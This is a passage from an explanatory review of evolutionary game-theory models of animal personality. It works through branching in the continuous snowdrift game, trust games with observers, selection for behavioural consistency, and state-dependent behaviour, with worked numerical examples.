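D(x) = (6 − 5.6x) − (4.56 − 3.2x) = 1.44 − 2.4x.

In a population that invests 0.3, a little extra investment adds 4.32 per unit to an individual's payoff and subtracts 3.60, so investment increases. In a population that invests 0.8, it adds 1.52 and subtracts 2.00, so investment decreases. At 0.6, the gain and the loss are both 2.64. The population therefore evolves towards an investment of 0.6 wherever it starts.

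### Why the population does not stay there

The gradient shows only that very small changes make no difference at 0.6, to a first approximation. Working out a mutant's full payoff among residents who invest 0.6 gives an invasion fitness of

0.2(y − 0.6)².

This is positive for every y other than 0.6. Mutants that invest 0.5 or 0.7, for example, do slightly better than the residents. Selection has brought the population to an investment level that does worse than every alternative.

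This is possible because payoffs depend on what everyone else does. While the population invests 0.3, investing more gives a higher payoff, so investment rises. But each increase changes the payoffs of all the other strategies. By the time the population reaches 0.6, investing either more or less than the residents gives a slightly higher payoff. The residents are then under disruptive selection, which favours extreme values over intermediate ones.

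Two separate conditions determine what happens at a point where the gradient is zero. The population evolves towards the point if D(x) falls as x rises, which means that 2B″ − C″ is negative. Once there, it can resist nearby mutants if B″ − C″ is negative. (The double primes measure how each curve bends; a flattening curve has a negative value.) The factor of two arises because total investment grows twice as fast when both partners invest more as when only a lone mutant does, so benefits flatten faster for an evolving population than for a single mutant. In the example, 2B″ − C″ = −5.6 + 3.2 = −2.4, and B″ − C″ = −2.8 + 3.2 = 0.4. The first condition holds and the second fails, so 0.6 is an evolutionary branching point.

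Hauert gives two other pairs of functions for which the gradient is also zero at 0.6, and they lead to quite different outcomes:

| Benefit B(z) | Cost C(x) | D(x) | Invasion fitness at 0.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4z² + 6z | −1.6x² + 4.56x | 1.44 − 2.4x | 0.2(y − 0.6)² | Evolves to 0.6, then splits |
| −1.5z² + 7z | −x² + 4.6x | 2.4 − 4x | −0.5(y − 0.6)² | Evolves to 0.6 and stays |
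| −0.5z² + 3.4z | −1.5x² + 4x | x − 0.6 | (y − 0.6)² | Evolves away from 0.6, to 0 or 1 |

### How the two types move apart

Far from the branching point, a successful mutant replaces the residents, but near it, two types can each invade the other and therefore coexist. In the first game in the table, for example, a mutant that invests 0.7 gains 0.056 over residents that invest 0.5, and a mutant that invests 0.5 gains the same amount over residents that invest 0.7.

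Now suppose that two types, investing x₁ and x₂, coexist and earn the same average payoff. A new mutant that invests y earns that average plus

0.2(y − x₁)(y − x₂).

If y lies between the two types, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the mutant does worse than both. If y lies outside them, the mutant does better. More extreme mutants therefore replace the members of each type, and the gap widens until one type invests 1 and the other invests nothing.

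The population has by then turned into the familiar two-strategy game. A full investor gets 3.44 with another full investor and 1.64 with a non-investor. A non-investor gets 4.60 and nothing, respectively. If n is the share of full investors, the two types do equally well when

1.64 + 1.80n = 4.60n,

which gives n ≈ 0.586. The population ends with about 59 per cent full investors and 41 per cent non-investors. The payoffs of rare mutants before and after the split are:

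| Investment of a rare mutant | Payoff when everyone else invests 0.6 | Payoff among 59% full investors and 41% non-investors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.096 | 2.694 |
| 0.25 | 3.049 | 2.657 |
| 0.5 | 3.026 | 2.644 |
| 0.75 | 3.029 | 2.657 |
| 1 | 3.056 | 2.694 |

Intermediate investors do worse because the cost curve flattens faster than the benefit curve. An investment of 0.5 has a cost of 1.88, nearly two thirds of the 2.96 for full investment. This is 0.40 more than the average cost of the two extremes. A half-investor's benefit is also higher than their average, because the first units of investment are worth most, but only by 0.35. The net loss of 0.05 is about 2 per cent of the average payoff, so selection against intermediates is weak in this example.

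The split also lowers everyone's payoff, from 3.02 in the uniform population to 2.69, although average investment hardly changes. Doebeli and colleagues called this outcome, in which individuals contribute unequally, the "Tragedy of the Commune". Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, adds that in human groups such differences in contribution could easily lead to conflict over fairness.

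### When types merge instead

The same mathematics also allows two distinct types to merge into one. In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki and Okada (2015) started with full cooperators and complete cheaters and asked whether their coexistence would survive small mutations in investment. With quadratic cost and benefit functions, it survives only if the cost curve flattens faster than the benefit curve. Otherwise, intermediate mutants do better than both extremes, and the two types evolve towards each other until they merge.

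In the second game in the table, for example, individuals who can invest only 0 or 1 play an ordinary snowdrift game, with a stable mixture of 63 per cent cooperators and 37 per cent defectors. But a mutant that invests 0.5 earns 0.125 more than either type in that mixture. Once such mutants can arise, the mixture breaks down and everyone ends up investing 0.6. One of the original types may die out first, but the other still evolves to invest 0.6. The average payoff rises from 3.48 to 3.84.

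Sasaki and Okada conclude that the continuous game is more likely to merge cooperators and cheaters than to keep them apart. If the benefit curve's squared term has a coefficient of −1.4, as in the splitting example, a branching point exists only if the cost curve's corresponding coefficient lies between −2.8 and −1.4. Above that range types merge, and below it the population moves away from the balance point. Branching never occurs in this model when each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

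The explanation therefore depends on how fitness losses rise with investment in a behaviour, which is an empirical question. If an animal has to stop feeding and climb to a lookout before it can guard at all, much of the loss comes at the start, which favours a split. But if the danger to a guppy inspecting a predator rises ever more steeply as it gets closer, the quadratic model predicts that all guppies will evolve the same moderate boldness. Measuring such curves in terms of fitness would be difficult, particularly since the relevant difference in curvature can be small.

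Evolution can also stop at an investment between zero and the maximum. With a benefit that levels off exponentially and a logarithmic cost, EvoLudo shows a population splitting into two branches, the upper of which stops at an investment of about 2.1, well below the permitted maximum. With more complicated functions, a population's starting point can determine whether it reaches the branching point.

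### Neighbours instead of random partners

In the models so far, partners meet at random. Classical branching is generally harder when individuals interact only with their neighbours. Mágori (2005) found this in a lattice model of competition for resources, where the competing strategies became partly separated in space. Parvinen, Ohtsuki and Wakano report that branching is impossible in a population of many identical islands if few individuals move between them.

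Hauert and Doebeli (2021), in *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, confirmed part of this for the continuous snowdrift game but found new ways for a population to diversify. They placed 10,000 individuals on a square grid, each playing with four neighbours. Classical branching occurred over a markedly smaller range of costs and benefits than with random partners. However, when selection was strong, so that small payoff differences strongly affected who reproduced, the simulated populations diversified over a much wider range than without spatial structure.

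The reason is that strong selection on a grid can favour mutants very different from the residents even where it eliminates those that differ slightly. For example, residents could resist all slightly more generous mutants but be invaded by a much more generous one. A population can then diversify if such a mutant arises through a rare large mutation or a series of small ones that survive by luck. In Hauert's *Interactive simulations complementing Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, populations diversified this way even in a prisoner's dilemma, where random pairing would have reduced all investment to nearly zero.

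These new forms of diversification mostly depend on the size of mutations. Hauert and Doebeli examined four examples in which typical mutations changed investment by 0.01. With steps of 0.0001, three of the four populations no longer diversified, and the fourth split much more slowly. Spatial structure can thus help selection produce distinct types, provided that mutation produces individuals who already differ noticeably from the rest, whereas classical branching needs only small variations. Biologists also know little about what happens when groups compete as well as individuals. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) leaves the spatial snowdrift version of that problem for future work.

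### Sharing the proceeds unequally

Partners in the basic game benefit equally from what they produce. In nature, partners often fight over it, as animals that hunt together may fight over the kill. Ito and Doebeli (2019), in *The joint evolution of cooperation and competition*, let two traits evolve at once: how much an individual invests in producing a shared reward, and how much it invests in securing a larger share. Both investments are costly.

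Competition of this kind never causes branching by itself in Ito and Doebeli's model, but it makes a split in cooperation more likely. Suppose the reward grows with total investment to the power p, and the cost of cooperating grows with an individual's own investment to the power q. Without competition, branching requires p to lie between 2q − 1 and q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the population stays uniform because p is below the lower limit of 0.6. With competition at the strength and cost that Ito and Doebeli used in most of their simulations, the lower limit falls below zero and the same population splits.

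The two traits reinforce each other, because an individual that contributes more gains more from securing a larger share, and a larger share makes contributing more profitable. In the simulations, the more cooperative types were consistently the more competitive ones, and populations sometimes contained three or four types instead of two. Average cooperation was also higher than in split populations without competition. These types differ in two correlated traits, which is closer to what biologists usually mean by personality than a difference in investment alone.

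Ito and Doebeli cite suggestive observations that high-ranking hover wasps defend their nest more often than low-ranking ones, and that high-ranking blue monkeys do more to defend the group's territory. But a good start in life could produce both high rank and vigorous defence, without any evolved split between types.

Some of their populations never stabilised but repeatedly branched, lost one branch and branched again, especially when the costs of cooperation and competition were very low. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015), in *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*, also found diversity that did not last, but selection had allowed it more than created it. Their 10,000 simulated players evolved both an investment level and a probability of taking part in a public goods game. Average behaviour at first cycled, then came close to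 a balance point where selection on either trait was very weak. Strategies drifted apart there, and in one run they formed two clusters close to full cooperation and full defection. The clusters persisted for more than 20,000 time steps until one disappeared, and the population quickly became uniform again.

### The problem of sexual reproduction

Adaptive dynamics in its basic form treats offspring as copies of a single parent, apart from mutations, but most animals whose personalities have been studied reproduce sexually. If many genes of small effect influence investment, the offspring of a full investor and a non-investor will tend to invest an intermediate amount. Random mating would therefore keep recreating the intermediates that selection removes.

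Suppose that a single gene with two variants determines how much an individual invests. Individuals with two "invest" variants invest 1, those with one invest 0.5 and those with none invest 0. If 59 per cent of the gene copies in the population are the "invest" variant and mating is random, 48 per cent of offspring are half-investors. In the worked example, half-investors lose only about 2 per cent of the average payoff, which is far too little for selection to keep them rare.

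In their 2006 review, *Disruptive selection and then what?*, Rueffler and colleagues explained that disruptive selection can itself favour ways around this problem. One is assortative mating, in which individuals prefer partners of their own type. Selection favours this preference because parents who have it seldom produce intermediate offspring. But animals must be able to recognise their own type, and if the preference becomes complete, the two types stop interbreeding and become separate species rather than two personalities within one species.

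Dominance avoids this difficulty. If a single "invest" variant is enough to make an individual invest fully, a population can mate at random without producing any half-investors. When the other variant has a 64 per cent share, 41 per cent of individuals (0.64 × 0.64) carry two copies of it and do not invest, while the remaining 59 per cent invest fully. This is the mixture that selection favours in this game, so the two types can remain in one interbreeding population indefinitely.

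This solution requires one gene, or a few, to have a large effect. Van Doorn and Dieckmann (2006), in *The long-term evolution of multilocus traits under frequency-dependent disruptive selection*, studied whether this could evolve when many genes initially influence the trait. In their simulations, variation first built up at many genes once the population reached the branching point, then became concentrated in fewer and fewer until only one still varied. The supergene of the white-throated sparrow similarly keeps two forms distinct even though they mostly mate with each other.

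These replies show that sexual reproduction need not prevent a split, but they add a condition to the theory. If branching has produced types by this route, a few genes should account for much of the difference between them. A trait that varies smoothly and depends on thousands of genes would need another explanation. Rueffler and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a single genotype evolves whose carriers can develop into either type.

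### Why an investor stays an investor

Evolutionary branching explains two of the three things that an account of behavioural types has to explain. It shows how distinct types can arise from a nearly uniform population, with no prior differences in state and no changes in the environment. It also explains why the types coexist, because each does better when it becomes rarer. It doesn't explain why an individual keeps its type, because the model fixes each individual's investment level at birth.

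This assumption matters because selection in the model works against intermediate investments, not against individuals that vary their investment. An animal that invests fully in 59 per cent of its encounters and nothing in the rest has an intermediate average, but never incurs the high cost of an intermediate investment. In the final population its payoff is 2.694, the same as that of the two fixed types. It could also have invaded the original population, in which everyone invested 0.6. Allowing mixed strategies therefore restores the equivalence between mixed and pure strategies found in the two-strategy game. Sasaki and Okada similarly point out that if investment represents a probability of cooperating instead of an amount of effort, all rare mutants do equally well at the balance point and nothing splits the population.

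An animal that could recognise its partner's type could invest nothing with full investors and invest fully with non-investors. It would earn 3.37 on average in the final population, a quarter more than either fixed type. Its advantage would shrink as such animals became common and met one another, but they would spread while rare unless recognition was unreliable or reduced their payoff too much.

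Ito and Doebeli acknowledge this restriction in their own model. They think it is reasonable to assume that investments do not depend on the partner when individuals cannot adjust them, for instance because they depend on body size. The assumption may also hold for a yeast cell whose genes largely set its enzyme production, but this is much less obvious for a guppy, which can turn back at any moment.

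## Models in which individuals watch and sort one another

An animal that can tell a full investor from a non-investor does better than both, but only because the two differ. Observers treat partners with good records differently from those with bad ones, which changes how selection acts on the behaviour they observe. Several models test whether this feedback between variation and observation can turn slight differences into lasting types.

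McNamara, Barta and Houston (2004), in *Variation in behaviour promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that variation can matter a great deal even without observers. Two partners play for at most ten rounds, for example, and the game ends as soon as either defects. Each player earns 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Each individual inherits n, the number of rounds it cooperates before defecting. If everyone has the same n, a mutant that defects one round earlier does better, and selection reduces n until everyone defects in the first round.

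Now suppose that a few individuals would cooperate for nine rounds. A player that cooperates for eight rounds and then defects gets 29 from such a partner, whereas an immediate defector gets 5. The patient player gets nothing from immediate defectors, who pay each other 1, but it still does better overall if more than 4 per cent of partners are cooperative. In a simplified version of the model, where cooperativeness varies continuously with mean μ and variance σ², the most successful level is

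μ − 1 + aσ²,

where a measures how much a player gains when both partners are more cooperative. Selection therefore favours more cooperation than the average once the variance exceeds 1/a.

In the full model, mutation supplied the variation. Below a critical mutation rate, nearly everyone defected immediately, and above it, most individuals cooperated for many rounds. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) similarly concludes that diversity promotes cooperation between repeated partners. But the 2004 model assumes that individuals differ, since n is fixed for life and mutation maintains the variation. Only the level of cooperation evolves.

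Partner choice works in much the same way. If individuals can leave a partner and look for a better one, variation in cooperativeness makes it worthwhile to be choosy, and choosiness penalises uncooperative individuals. But this pushes everyone towards more cooperation, so something else must keep supplying uncooperative individuals for choosiness to remain worthwhile. Observers can maintain two types only if they make intermediate behaviour do worse than both extremes.

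### A trust game with observers

McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, found conditions in which observers do this. In their game, a first player decides whether to trust a second player, who can then cooperate or defect:

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not trust | Has no choice to make | s | s |
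| Trusts | Cooperates | r | r |
| Trusts | Defects | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs satisfy 0 < s < r < 1. Suppose s is 0.3 and r is 0.6. A trusted second player gets 1 by defecting and only 0.6 by cooperating. If the players know nothing about each other, the second player would therefore defect, so the first player does not trust, and both get 0.3 instead of the 0.6 they could have had.

Every individual plays both roles with many random partners, and separate genes control its behaviour in each role. As second player, it cooperates with an inherited probability p, its trustworthiness. As first player, it belongs to one of several types. Accepters always trust, rejecters never do, and samplers look at n of the second player's past decisions. A sampler of type k trusts if at least k of them were cooperative. Sampling reduces the sampler's payoff by c, whether or not it then trusts.

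Trusting a partner with trustworthiness p earns the first player 0.6p on average, which is more than the 0.3 from not trusting only if p is above 0.5. If all second players had the same p, either accepting or rejecting everyone would be best, and samplers would lose c without gaining anything. Samplers can gain only if some second players have p above 0.5 and others have p below it.

Samplers in turn affect which p is best. A second player earns 1 − 0.4p from an accepter, so accepters favour complete untrustworthiness. Rejecters pay it 0.3 whatever its p and have no influence. From a sampler it earns

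0.3 + a(0.7 − 0.4p),

where a is the probability that it passes the sampler's test. More trustworthiness makes passing likelier but reduces what the second player can take once it has passed.

### Why two observations can produce two types

If samplers look at one past decision, the probability of passing is p. A rise in trustworthiness from 0 to 0.1 then improves the chance of acceptance as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. If samplers look at two decisions and require both to be cooperative, the probability is p². The rise from 0 to 0.1 then adds only one percentage point, while the rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 17. A little trustworthiness therefore barely improves the chance of acceptance by such samplers, but it still reduces the payoff from those who accept.

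The next table gives a second player's payoff from each kind of first player, and its average payoff when there are 0.77 accepters for every sampler:

| Trustworthiness p | From an accepter | From a sampler, one of one | From a sampler, two of two | Average, one of one | Average, two of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.645 | 0.581 |
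| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.658 | 0.588 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.643 | 0.601 |
| 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With one observation, the average payoff has a single peak near p = 0.5. Changing the ratio of accepters to samplers moves this peak but cannot split it, because the payoff is a quadratic function of p that always curves downwards. With two observations, the payoff falls and then rises as p increases, and p = 0 and p = 0.875 give equal payoffs. Selection is disruptive, as at a branching point, but here the first players' behaviour creates the dip between the peaks.

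The exact ratio can be found by comparing payoffs. If there are m accepters per sampler, trustworthiness p changes a second player's total payoff, relative to p = 0, by

−0.4mp + 0.7p² − 0.4p³.

The upper peak is as high as the one at zero only if this expression and its slope both equal zero, which happens only at p = 0.875 and m ≈ 0.77. Complete untrustworthiness is best if there are more accepters than this, and the trustworthy do better if there are fewer.

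This calculation covers only the second player's side of the game and takes the accepters and strict samplers as given. A population of second players at exactly 0 and 0.875 would not sustain the strict samplers. More lenient samplers, who require only one cooperative decision out of two, would still reject everyone at level 0, but they would accept 98 per cent of those at 0.875, compared with 77 per cent for strict samplers. Strict sampling does better only if enough second players have a trustworthiness above 0 but below 0.5, because these players are bad partners who sometimes pass the lenient test. Mutation can supply such players.

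### Simulated equilibria, cycles and mutation

McNamara and colleagues simulated an infinite population to find out what happens when both sides evolve. The value of p could range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and mutations moved an offspring's p one step up or down. Without sampling, the most common value of p was always zero.

With one observation, the distribution of p always had a single peak. Whether sampling evolved depended on the mutation rate. In simulations with the payoffs used above, where sampling reduced a player's payoff by 0.005, samplers gained nothing when 0.2 or 2 per cent of offspring differed from their parent by one step. When 20 per cent did, second players varied enough to make sampling worthwhile, and the most common level of trustworthiness rose above zero.

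With two observations, some populations reached a stable state in which the distribution of trustworthiness had two peaks. In one example, with s = 0.56, r = 0.77 and c = 0.04, first players were a mixture of accepters, rejecters and samplers, most of them strict. Second players were either completely untrustworthy or fairly trustworthy. This spread in trustworthiness made sampling worthwhile, and the mixture of samplers and accepters maintained the spread.

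Other populations never settled. While second players were mostly trustworthy, accepters spread, which favoured untrustworthy second players. As these became common, rejecters did better and accepters became rare. Selection then favoured trustworthiness again, and the cycle repeated. McNamara and colleagues tried 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, costs and mutation rates for each of two, three and four observations. Two-peaked and unstable outcomes both became more common as the number of observations rose.

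Mutation therefore has a larger role here than in evolutionary branching, which needs only rare, small variations. In the two-peaked example, 16 per cent of offspring differed from their parent by one step. Mutation alone could favour trustworthiness by constantly supplying samplers, even if sampling brought no net benefit. McNamara and colleagues limited this effect by making mutations from unconditional types to samplers relatively rare, so selection had to keep the samplers in the population. The outcomes did not depend on the starting frequencies, so the two peaks did not require a population that already contained two types.

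The model assumes that p lasts for life and can differ between individuals. The distribution of p evolves, along with the mixture of first players. The evolved types differ in how consistently they act. An individual with p = 0 defects every time, but one with p = 0.875 defects in one encounter out of eight. If the two were equally common, the repeatability of cooperation would be about 0.78. The model does not explain why a second player could not behave well while samplers are watching and badly afterwards.

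The model also simplifies how information spreads. Samplers can always see n past decisions, although a second player whom nobody trusts would have no decisions to show. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their conclusion applies to any way of learning about others that itself reduces the learner's payoff, including gossip and reading facial expressions. The model is limited as an account of personality as a whole because payoffs in the two roles do not affect each other. It therefore predicts that trusting individuals are no more trustworthy than the rest, which trust experiments could test.

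### When being predictable pays

In the hawk–dove argument of Dall, Houston and McNamara, an animal benefits from sticking to its reputation because others are watching. *On the coevolution of social responsiveness and behavioural consistency* (Wolf, Van Doorn and Weissing, 2011) turned this argument into a formal model. Dingemanse and Wolf note that the results also apply to other games with two pure strategies in which the equilibrium is a mixture, including the snowdrift game.

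An unresponsive individual in the model inherits a probability p of choosing one of the two actions, say cooperation, and uses that probability with every partner. A responsive individual looks at what its partner did in the partner's previous encounter and chooses the best response to that action. In a snowdrift game, it therefore does the opposite of what the partner did last. Being responsive reduces its payoff slightly.

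In a snowdrift game, suppose a clear road is worth 3 to each driver and the labour of clearing it subtracts 1, shared if both dig. Two diggers then get 2.5 each, a lone digger gets 2, a driver who sits while the other digs gets 3, and two sitters get nothing. Without responsive drivers, 80 per cent of acts are cooperative. If half of the drivers dig 70 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent, a driver's last act is weak evidence of which half the driver belongs to, so a responsive driver chooses the better action slightly more often than the others do.

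Its average advantage, before the cost of responding, is

δ × variance of p.

Here δ is the gain from cooperating instead of defecting against a defector (2 in this game) plus the gain from defecting instead of cooperating against a cooperator (0.5). The variance is 0.01, so the advantage is 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025 per encounter. Responsive drivers spread if responding reduces their payoff by less than this.

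This formula gives the variation needed to start the loop. If the cost were 0.02, the variance would have to exceed 0.008, a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in individuals' tendency to cooperate. A population of identical mixers would not change. But selection in this game acts only weakly against differences that leave the average unchanged, so mutation and drift can build up enough variation for observers to start spreading.

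Responsive drivers then change what is best for everyone else. A driver who always sits gets 3 from each of them, because they have learned to dig. One who always digs gets 2. But a driver who digs 80 per cent of the time at random gets only 1.8, because the responsive partner often prepares for the wrong action. Compared with a suitable mixture of habitual diggers and sitters, a driver who mixes loses

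δp(1 − p)

in each encounter with a responsive partner. The loss is zero only at p = 0 and p = 1, where the driver is completely predictable.

Responsive drivers cannot take over, because habitual sitters exploit them. When responsiveness lowers a driver's payoff by 0.02, the three types do equally well if about 48 per cent of drivers are responsive, 30 per cent always sit and 22 per cent always dig. All three earn about 2.11 per encounter. A driver who still digs at random 80 per cent of the time earns 1.92, which is 9 per cent less, so selection against unpredictability is fairly strong. The repeatability of digging is about 0.52, compared with 0.06 before responsive drivers appeared.

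Observation of this kind creates personalities but does not promote cooperation. Cooperation falls from 80 per cent of acts to just under half, partly because many drivers now exploit the responsive ones by never digging. Average payoffs fall from 2.4 to 2.11, and nobody benefits from the change in the long run.

Wolf and colleagues simulated the same process in a hawk–dove game with a prize of 0.3 and a loss of 1 from injury, where animals should escalate 30 per cent of the time. They began with populations of 5,000 pure hawks, 5,000 pure doves or a balanced mixture of the two. Without responsive individuals, all three populations evolved towards animals that each mixed the two actions. This fits the earlier evidence that finite populations often favour mixing, and shows that starting with pure types is not enough to make them persist here.

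*The evolution of animal personalities* (Wolf and Weissing, 2009) describes another simulation, in which mutations that made individuals responsive could occur only after 30,000 generations. Responsive animals then spread, and the unresponsive ones split into consistent hawks and consistent doves. Small differences from mutation and drift were enough to start the process.

### What this model explains that the trust game does not

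In both models, observers profit from differences between individuals and make those differences larger. The trust game assumes that each individual's trustworthiness is fixed for life and explains why its level varies among individuals. In the model of Wolf and colleagues, individuals can mix the two actions in any proportion, but those who always repeat the same one do best, so consistency results from selection.

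The model still assumes that each unresponsive individual uses the same p throughout its life, which gives observers a weak pattern to exploit at the beginning. A more flexible animal could have a separate probability for every encounter. Wolf and colleagues did not model this, but they expect similar results because mutation and drift would sometimes make individuals' tendencies similar across successive encounters, and observers could spread at those times.

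The model also predicts that only part of the population will be consistent. Responsive individuals change their actions from partner to partner, although their responsiveness is itself a lasting characteristic. Unlike the birds of Cavailles and colleagues, which respond to the food supply, they respond to one another, so consistent partners benefit from being predictable.

Predictability can be beneficial in other situations too. Two animals that have to coordinate, for example while caring for young, both gain if each knows what the other will do. Where individuals compete for partners, a reliable one may be more attractive. A parent that always does little may force its mate to do more. But predictability is harmful if others can exploit it, so being observed does not favour consistency in every game.

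The loop also requires useful information. Wolf and colleagues assume that responsive individuals observe one past act without error, although they argue that the results hold with some errors. In many groups, it may be hard to observe the right individual even once. *Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging* points out that the membership of fish shoals often changes so often that a fish may be unable to learn its companions' habits. For guppies inspecting a predator, the explanation would therefore work best if the same fish met repeatedly or if a brief observation was enough.

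### Sorting individuals by what they did before

An individual's earlier behaviour may affect whom it interacts with later. Individuals can therefore influence selection on one another's behaviour even without choosing how to respond to each partner. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games*, studied this with two successive public goods games.

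Individuals play the first game in random groups of ten, with contributions of one unit and a multiplication factor of r₁. In one version of the model, only those who contributed go on to a second game, with factor r₂. In the other, everybody plays again, but first-round cooperators and defectors play in separate groups. Every individual inherits one strategy for each round, and mutations change the two strategies independently, so an individual can cooperate in both rounds, only one, or neither.

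A rare individual who cooperates twice among defectors loses 1 − r₁/10 in the first round. It then plays the second round by itself and gets back its whole contribution multiplied by r₂, a gain of r₂ − 1. It does better than the defectors if

r₂ > 2 − r₁/10.

With r₁ = 2.8, for instance, r₂ must exceed 1.72. The second game would be a social dilemma in a full group of ten, but not for an individual who receives the whole pot.

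As two-round cooperators spread, their second-round groups grow, and it becomes profitable to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. These defectors make the second game less valuable, so fewer individuals contribute in the first round to enter it. Over a range of r₂, the population cycles through the strategies, and for higher values it settles at a stable mixture.

When first-round defectors also play again, the two strategies become correlated. Salahshour's measure of consistency is equivalent to the share of first-round cooperators who cooperate in the second round, minus the share of first-round defectors who do. If the shares were 70 and 30 per cent, it would be 0.4. A value of zero would mean that behaviour in one round did not help predict behaviour in the other. In both the equations and the simulations, the measure was never negative for any multiplier examined,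 and it was highest close to the point at which two-round cooperation becomes advantageous.

Group size explains this. Only individuals who contribute in the first game can join the cooperators' second game, so fewer tend to enter it. As in the voluntary public goods game, each unit contributed returns more to the contributor in a smaller group. If three of the ten cooperate in the first round and r₂ is 4.8, each of the three gets back 1.6 for every unit they contribute in the second, while each of the other seven gets back only about 0.69. Cooperation is therefore more rewarding among those who have already cooperated, and selection links two strategies that had no built-in connection.

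This result concerns consistency across situations. Each individual keeps its two inherited strategies, and the association between them evolves. This is close to what biologists mean by correlated behaviours, but the model does not show that an animal would behave the same way if it faced the first game again. Offspring also inherit both strategies from a single parent. In a sexual population, mating would keep separating the strategies unless their genes lay close together. For unlinked genes, random mating halves the association every generation, so selection would have to rebuild it continually.

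### Evolving perceptions instead of fixed acts

An individual may also have a lasting way of judging situations, but act differently as those situations change. *Perceptual rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) models this with a public goods game in groups of five. Individuals inherit one belief about the personal benefit of contributing and another about the cost, and they contribute if they perceive the benefit as larger. But the real benefit and cost determine how many offspring they leave.

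When individuals relied only on their own beliefs, cooperation evolved no more readily than with fixed strategies. Their beliefs still varied widely, because selection affected only whether the perceived benefit exceeded the perceived cost. A mild pessimist and an extreme one behaved alike and did equally well, so much of the variation in beliefs had no effect on behaviour.

Salahshour then added a third inherited trait, s, which determines how much an individual relies on the beliefs of others. If A is the individual's own perceived benefit minus cost and B is the average for the rest of its group, it cooperates when

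(1 − s)A + sB > 0.

For example, an individual with A = 0.3 and s = 0.6 cooperates unless B is below −0.2, so it contributes in optimistic and mildly pessimistic groups but not in strongly pessimistic ones. An individual with s = 0 behaves the same way in every group.

Cooperation now evolved over a wider range of conditions, and different types coexisted. Many individuals relied very little or very heavily on others, and the rest fell in a continuous range between. At intermediate multipliers, those who thought well of contributing tended to rely more on others, while those who thought badly of it mostly ignored them. This makes sense in terms of payoffs, because listening to the group can stop an optimist from contributing among defectors but can only persuade a pessimist to give up the advantage of defecting.

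A simpler version, in which each trait could only be 0 or 1, helps to explain why no type took over. Salahshour checked all eight possible types and found that none was an ESS. Defectors who ignore the group do better than optimists, individuals who have no view of their own and follow the group do better than these defectors, and optimists do better than the followers. These relationships led to a stable mixture in groups of five and produced cycles over part of the range in groups of three.

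Salahshour describes the results as consistent personalities, but the term means less here than in the model of Wolf and colleagues. Traits are fixed for life if inheritance is genetic, and each individual in the well-mixed population plays only one game. Evolution explains why types coexist and why beliefs correlate with reliance on others, but the model assumes that individuals keep these traits. If the same equations represent people imitating one another, as Salahshour suggests they can, individuals may change their beliefs and the model no longer provides lasting types.

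Mutation also supplies much of the variety. In the main simulations, each trait mutated in one offspring per thousand, and a mutant could take any value in the permitted range. Limiting mutations to small changes gave similar results, so the types do not depend on large ones. But the wide spread of private beliefs reflects weak selection as well as any advantage of being different.

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) go further by letting individuals recognise each other's dispositions. Each individual inherits a degree of altruism between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to its partner's payoff relative to its own. Partners know each other's altruism and choose actions that neither would want to change alone. Natural selection again depends on the real payoffs.

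Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get R each. An individual prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner if its altruism exceeds (5 − R)/5. It prefers to cooperate even with a defector if its altruism exceeds 1/5. When R is 4.5, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. Individuals below 0.1 always defect, those above 0.2 always cooperate, and those in between cooperate only with partners who will do the same.

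Such conditional cooperators can exist only if R is above 4, the same threshold at which cooperation began to evolve in the simulations. They withhold cooperation from the selfish, so a purely selfish individual loses the benefit of interacting with them. Salahshour and Couzin found that several of these types coexisted, whether individuals interacted with random partners or with neighbours.

An individual's altruism is again fixed for life, but its actions can vary between partners. Evolution produces both the mix of dispositions and the rules of behaviour that follow from them. However, partners see one another's altruism perfectly and without any loss of fitness, whereas observers in the trust game had to infer trustworthiness from a few past acts. If a selfish individual could imitate the signs of altruism, it would receive cooperation without returning it, which would reduce the advantage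 of recognising others.

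## Models in which an individual's condition keeps its behaviour stable

Observers can make consistency worthwhile, but even without them, an animal may benefit from repeating its earlier behaviour if that behaviour has changed its state. For example, a fish that has grown large by feeding boldly can stay bold at less risk. Dingemanse and Wolf define state to include an animal's surroundings as well as its body and brain.

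When behaviour depends on state, all members of a population can follow the same rule and still behave differently. If every fish inherits the rule "leave the shelter when your reserves are low", lean fish will be bold and fat fish cautious. Lean fish may also fight harder over food, since one state can affect many decisions. This does not explain why animals differ in state or why the differences last, two questions that Dingemanse and Wolf raised. Some states, such as an adult's skeletal size, hardly change, while others, such as energy reserves, can change within a day.

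### Feedback that erases differences and feedback that enlarges them

Hungry animals often take more risks. *State-dependent behavior and alternative behavioral strategies in brown trout* cites green sea turtles, which choose richer but more dangerous feeding areas when they are in poor condition, and young salmon, which spend more of the day outside their shelters when food is short. Such boldness tends to disappear through negative feedback, because the hungry animal eats more, its reserves catch up with those of its companions, and it becomes as cautious as they are.

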